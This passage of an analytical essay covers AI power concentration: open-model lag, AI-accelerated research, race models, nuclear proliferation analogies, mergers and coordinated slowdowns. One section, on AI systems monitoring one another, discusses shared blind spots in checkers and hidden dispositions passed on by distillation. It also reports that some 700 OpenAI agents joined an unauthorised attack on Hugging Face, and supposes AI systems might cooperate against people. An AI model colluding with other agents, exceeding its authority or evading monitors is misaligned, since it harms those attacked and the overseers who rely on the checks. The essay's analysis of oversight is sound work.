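People who rely on open models also have to wait for them to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged the best closed models by about four months since January. The AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put it at more than six months in general but only three months for certain abilities.

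The size of the gap depends on the task. By Moonshot's own measurements, K3 scored 42% on a set of very long programming jobs, compared with 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On a set of very hard expert questions, without tools, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Moonshot notes that Fable 5's safeguards redirected 35% of the programming jobs to a weaker model, which may have lowered its score. An ordinary customer would have met the same safeguards, so the open model may still have been the better choice for those jobs.

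Whether four months matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind trails by a factor of

2^(*L* ÷ *D*).

| Capability doubles every | Gap after a 4-month lag | Gap after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
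| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

One such measure is the length of the jobs a model can finish, in hours of human work. If the open model can finish a four-hour job, a leader's model that is ahead by a factor of two can finish an eight-hour job, and one ahead by a factor of 16 can finish a 64-hour job, or eight working days. Neither factor translates directly into power, because a model that can do eight days of work unaided may be only slightly more useful for some purposes and decisive for others.

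At the slower rates of progress, the difference in computing power matters far more than the lag between models. A city with 64 chips and last spring's model has a model two or three times worse than OpenAI's, but about ten thousand times less computing power. If progress were very fast, the lag itself would be a serious source of power.

The published lag also leaves out unreleased models, which a developer's staff may use for months before customers can. If a company kept a model to itself for three months and an open equivalent appeared four months after release, everyone relying on open models would be seven months behind the company's staff.

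Governments could lengthen the lag too. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models become dangerous enough.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Progress could become that fast if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. People often loosely call this recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) instead defines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if the supply of human labour, training compute and other outside resources stops growing. Two METR researchers wrote the paper with seven other economists to find out whether to expect AI to improve faster (METR, 2026).

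The paper argues that whether AI progress accelerates depends on how strongly each improvement feeds into the next, so automating all AI research would not be sufficient, contrary to a common assumption. Suppose every research job is automated, and making a model 10% better helps make its successor a further 8% better, which leads to another 6.4%, and so on. The gains would shrink toward zero and add up to 50%. If the first 10% instead led to 12%, and that to 14.4%, each gain would be larger than the last until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limited progress.

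In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had doubled the pace of its progress, the threshold at which it has promised stronger security and monitoring. It invited METR to check, and METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and published its findings on 5 November.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had seen test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three internal ones more capable than any the public had used. The rate of progress had roughly doubled around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess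 was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check that last figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for it from the public version. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic has become less confident that it is below the threshold. It said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's range includes speeds well below double. And if AI caused only 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Whether 1.8 times is enough depends on how strictly one reads Anthropic's rule.

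Other evidence suggests that AI is helping considerably. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

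OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI estimated that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of those writing the code that runs finished models. Tasks that agents cannot do may hold back the whole process, although both success rates are rising quickly.

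None of this yet shows self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up once, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to keep speeding up. Epoch AI found a similar earlier speed-up in three of four measures of AI capability since 2023, apparently because developers had begun training models to reason step by step. Computing power was also still growing throughout METR's period, so nobody knows whether the faster pace would continue without more chips.

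*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a more alarming view. It emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding makes such a future more credible, but developers may not see a bottleneck until they reach it, and one year of data from one company is a weak basis for such an important forecast.

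### Whether followers can keep up

Faster AI research would not necessarily concentrate power if everyone sped up equally. Suppose capability doubles every four months and open models are four months behind the leading models. If AI then doubled the pace of research for both, capability would double every two months and the lag would shrink to two months, so the leading models would still be twice as capable as the open ones.

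If only the leaders sped up, their capability would double six times over the next year and the followers' three times, so a twofold gap would become sixteenfold. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that in such a world middle-sized countries might never catch up if AI continues to need enormous amounts of energy, computing power and money.

Followers can speed up their own research with open models, which are now good at programming, and they can learn from the leaders' models by distillation. But OpenAI's median researcher now uses $600,000 of AI a year at list prices, and followers cannot easily match that or run as many experiments as the leaders. Anthropic's restrictions on distillation may slow followers further.

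So far, the public record suggests open models have kept up. Moonshot released K3 about nine months after Anthropic's progress sped up, and it came close to the best public models on many tests. The gap between K3 and the models that leading developers keep for their own staff could be larger, and outsiders would not see it. OpenAI says governments should require developers to measure and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Such reports would be much more useful for judging the balance of power if they also included how far a company's best internal model was ahead of the best open one.

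## Are many holders of powerful technology safer than a few?

If open models and rival developers keep up with the leaders, several companies and countries will hold very capable AI at the same time. The earlier calculation of the risk from many holders treated each holder's risk as fixed, whatever the others did. But holders react to one another. They may cut corners to get ahead, or act more carefully because a rival could retaliate, and some may eventually absorb the rest.

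### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of caution between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

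A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team gives up a little caution, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating an equally cautious rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

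*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve everyone's caution, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own skill or every team's. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. A higher *μ* means skill matters more to winning and recklessness matters less.

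| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 5 | 5 teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. In this model, the race is never more dangerous when teams are ignorant of skill than when they know it. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team is only as cautious as its lead allows, so a close race is very dangerous.

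Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. They also recommend building trust and sharing discoveries, since less enmity reduces the danger in every case.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part, and the race ends when one team succeeds. The model therefore compares ways to reach a single holder, and cannot show whether five holders could coexist safely. It also counts a working AI as a success even if its owner uses it to take over a country. A team that fears such a takeover has high enmity in the model, which makes it race harder, so fear of concentrated power can make the technology less safe.

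### Luck and laggards

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states, so the weaker one sometimes wins. This changes the conclusion about secrecy, because openness now usually makes the race safer than when each state knows only its own capability. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if the gap is large or abandon caution if it is small. The first effect is larger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb and later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

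A competitor that is behind may also be more dangerous than one that is level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a risky technology, each of which can wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is far behind tends to give up. But a capable state just behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe version, because it would probably lose otherwise. Helping that state catch up would reduce the shared risk, while helping a weak or friendly one catch up could increase it.

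An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that unequal access creates dangers of its own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The game was simplified, so it cannot show how a company's board would behave.

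### Three laboratories and a common rule

Recent economic models mostly support Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. With enough firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

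Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this problem with illustrative numbers. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
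|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing on research, so the levels are not forecasts. The comparison between arrangements is more informative. A racing laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner and improves its odds of becoming the market leader. A common rule makes all three slow down together, so none falls behind the others.

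By Gan's formula, a single laboratory would choose the same pace as three laboratories under the common rule, because it would bear all the danger and have nobody to beat. The rule therefore protects against accidents as well as a monopoly does, while keeping rivals who could stop any one laboratory from seizing power. Merging three laboratories into two would achieve much less. But each laboratory would gain by secretly breaking the rule, so somebody has to enforce it.

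In Gan's model, full openness also removes the incentive to race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the coordinated pace. This result favors openness, but actual releases come late and omit a great deal, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the findings too. His model also doesn't include people who would use the findings to cause harm.

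Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. But their model, like Gan's, is about unsafe development and leaves out the chance that a successful developer would abuse its position. Anyone using such results to justify a merger would first have to account for Forethought's concerns about coups.

### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied example of what happens after a race, because several states have had them for decades. In 1981 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread might make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win with tolerable losses, and they can't expect that against a country whose surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Even a small arsenal is enough to deter them, because an attacker can't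 be sure of destroying all of it.

Waltz expected new nuclear states to behave as cautiously as the old ones, and he did not think this required unusually wise rulers. He argued that a dictator who wants to stay in power has as much reason to avoid destruction as a president does, and that a weak country is unlikely to survive a mistake.

Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, replied that armed forces, not abstract states, look after nuclear weapons. Officers may favour attacking before a rival grows stronger, leave missiles in vulnerable places out of habit, or hide faults to protect their careers. The debate between the two political scientists became a book in 1995.

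Sagan also argued that complicated organisations have accidents even when everyone wants to avoid them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order to take off, and pilots prepared to launch interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway. The alarm was a safety device, so adding safeguards can also add ways for things to go wrong.

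Leaders sometimes accept such risks for military advantage. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this increased the chance of "something foolish down the chain of command".

### What the record since 1945 can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, while the number of nuclear states has grown from one to nine. Waltz's supporters can fairly point out that many people expected worse. Yet if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%. The record makes a yearly risk above about 4% unlikely, but it is consistent with both a dangerous 1% and a fairly safe 0.1%.

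The record also contains little evidence about large numbers of holders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Treaties, American protection of allies and pressure on would-be nuclear states helped to prevent that, so nobody has observed a world with as many nuclear states as Waltz was willing to accept. The effect of new holders is also hard to isolate, because arsenals, warning systems and the locks on warheads were changing at the same time.

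India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz's supporters can argue that the fighting stayed limited because both sides had the bomb, while Sagan's supporters can argue that Pakistan's army started the fighting because it felt protected by the bomb. Both may be right, since nuclear weapons can discourage a large war while encouraging smaller ones.

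Waltz was probably right that the fear of retaliation makes governments more careful, and Sagan was right that this fear does not prevent accidents. Sagan's argument also applies much more easily than Waltz's to AI, because complicated organisations will run it.

### Why AI is not like the bomb

Waltz favoured a slow spread that gave each new nuclear state time to learn. A bomb programme takes years and needs plants that inspectors can look for, whereas thieves can copy an AI model's weights in hours. Within days, a technology with three holders could have thousands, including people with nothing to lose. Deterrence works poorly against such people, and it also fails if the victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease cannot tell who was responsible.

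Progress in AI is also easier to hide than progress in nuclear weapons. Instruments on other continents can detect the tremors from a nuclear test, but a developer's unreleased models leave no such trace. Its rivals might underestimate those models and feel no need for caution, or overestimate them and panic. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that either mistake can matter.

Finally, private companies hold most of the technology. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A company has no cities for a rival to threaten, so Waltz's argument hardly applies to it. But a government can inspect a company, fine it or imprison its executives, which nobody can easily do to a nuclear power. Private ownership therefore makes AI easier to control than nuclear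 weapons, as long as the government is stronger than the company and does not collude with it.

### Can AI systems check one another?

Naam hopes for a different kind of restraint, in which developers use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". A company might have a rival's model read the code its own model writes before running it, or watch for signs that its agents were exceeding their instructions. AI systems can read far more than human inspectors can, so this would be useful if the checkers were reliable.

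The independence of those who check for dangerous actions matters as much as their number. Suppose each checker misses 20% of dangerous actions. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, all three miss only 0.8% of these actions. But if 10% of dangerous actions exploit a blind spot that all three share, all three miss about 10.1%. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would hardly help, just as extra keyholders add little protection when one person appoints them all.

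To be reasonably independent, the checkers must differ in at least three ways. They need different makers, so that one dishonest employee cannot tamper with all of them. They need different training, because two companies that adapt the same open model may inherit the same faults. They also need to answer to different people, each of whom wants to know about the problem.

Different training may be the hardest to achieve. Followers often catch up by distillation, which trains their models on the leader's outputs and may copy its mistakes or even a hidden disposition. So this cheap way of adding holders can make them less independent. A public body could reduce the problem by funding a few models built with separate data and methods, even if they were somewhat weaker than the best.

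In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined July's unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. This shows that having many agents does not guarantee that they will restrain one another. These agents had the same maker and probably much the same training, so the attack does not show that systems from different makers would also join forces.

Rival owners have a reason to expose one another's faults, but also to exaggerate them. If several models share a fault, their owners may all prefer to keep quiet about it. Highly capable systems loyal to no human, whoever made them, might also benefit from cooperating against people. Nobody has tested this possibility in realistic conditions, so relying on AI checkers as the only safeguard would be unwise.

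A checker also needs a way to alert outsiders, such as a court or regulator, who can shut down the dangerous system. An AI that detects a coup is of little use if it can report only to the people carrying it out. Mutual checking is therefore worth developing alongside divided control, but it is a poor substitute for it.

### Do several holders stay several?

A world that starts with five strong holders may not keep all five. In ancient China, seven major states competed for more than two centuries before one of them, Qin, weakened the others' alliances against it and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. In Europe, by contrast, coalitions kept Louis XIV and Napoleon from dominating the continent. Competition among several powers can therefore preserve them or produce a single winner, depending partly on whether the threatened powers unite in time.

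Suppose five AI developers have 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the relevant capacity. None has a majority, and the smaller four could outmatch the largest if they all cooperated. But if the two largest allied, they would have 65%, and the other three could not stop them. The number of holders is therefore a poor measure of safety when a few of them could form a dominant alliance, which takes less time than building a large company.

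Companies can concentrate power by merging, as states can by conquest. The US Department of Defense counted 51 major aerospace and defence contractors in the early 1990s and five by 2022. The government encouraged some of these mergers because it expected to buy fewer weapons after the Cold War. A government might also encourage AI developers to merge if it wanted better security or lower costs.

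New companies can offset mergers. The number of companies developing language models has risen, and newcomers can start from a strong open-weight model. But even many small newcomers do not make up for the loss of a leading competitor. According to Segal, the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. If a lead in AI research compounds, even a small early advantage could decide which developers survive.

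Competition authorities should therefore look at the balance among the strongest developers, including their exclusive partnerships and shared suppliers, and not just count companies. Keeping several holders separate takes continuing effort, because a single merger can end that separation and is hard to undo.

### Slowing down together

Some leaders of AI companies say they would prefer a slower race if their competitors slowed too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In September, Amodei publicly called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk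 soon expressed support.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*, and safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If *h* measures the danger of racing ahead of safety, then:

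- both firms race if *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*);
- racing and pacing are both stable if *h* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*;
- pacing is stable and permanent racing is not if *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a public commitment could move both from racing to pacing. The model also helps explain why firms that all want safety may still race, since those that consider the danger small have little reason to stop.

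Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose safe progress is half as fast as full speed, and a firm can hide its work for six months. By secretly working at full speed, it gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information increased the danger, but teams could not adjust their caution after seeing what rivals did. Independent evaluators are therefore more promising than that model implies.

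Coordination is usually easier among few companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, companies that distrust each other enough race until disaster strikes. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of being one that would never stop, a company with one rival can be 95% confident that its rival is willing to stop. With nine rivals, the chance that all of them are willing falls to 63%. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that when rational companies can see immediately that another has stopped, the upper limit on competition is the same however many companies there are. Better monitoring can therefore partly make up for having more companies.

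One company's example may not be enough to slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible promise to slow down to make competitors slow down too, but Gan finds that the response depends on the number of laboratories and the value of winning. When one of two laboratories slows slightly, the other slows as well. When there are three, the others slow only if winning is worth more than three times what a laboratory is worth without it, and when there are five, more than fifteen times; otherwise they speed up. The White House accord that six companies signed in September does not solve this problem, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

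Critics reasonably warn that government intervention could protect the existing leaders and their profits. If pacing is easier among three companies than among ten, those three have a respectable argument for keeping everyone else out. A pacing agreement would be less likely to become a cartel if it applied the same limits to anyone training a model above a certain level of capability, and if newcomers could reach that level on equal terms.

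Countries and companies that stay below the limit would also want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact could spread many of AI's benefits while few actors held its most dangerous capabilities, but the follower would need a way to make the leader keep sharing.
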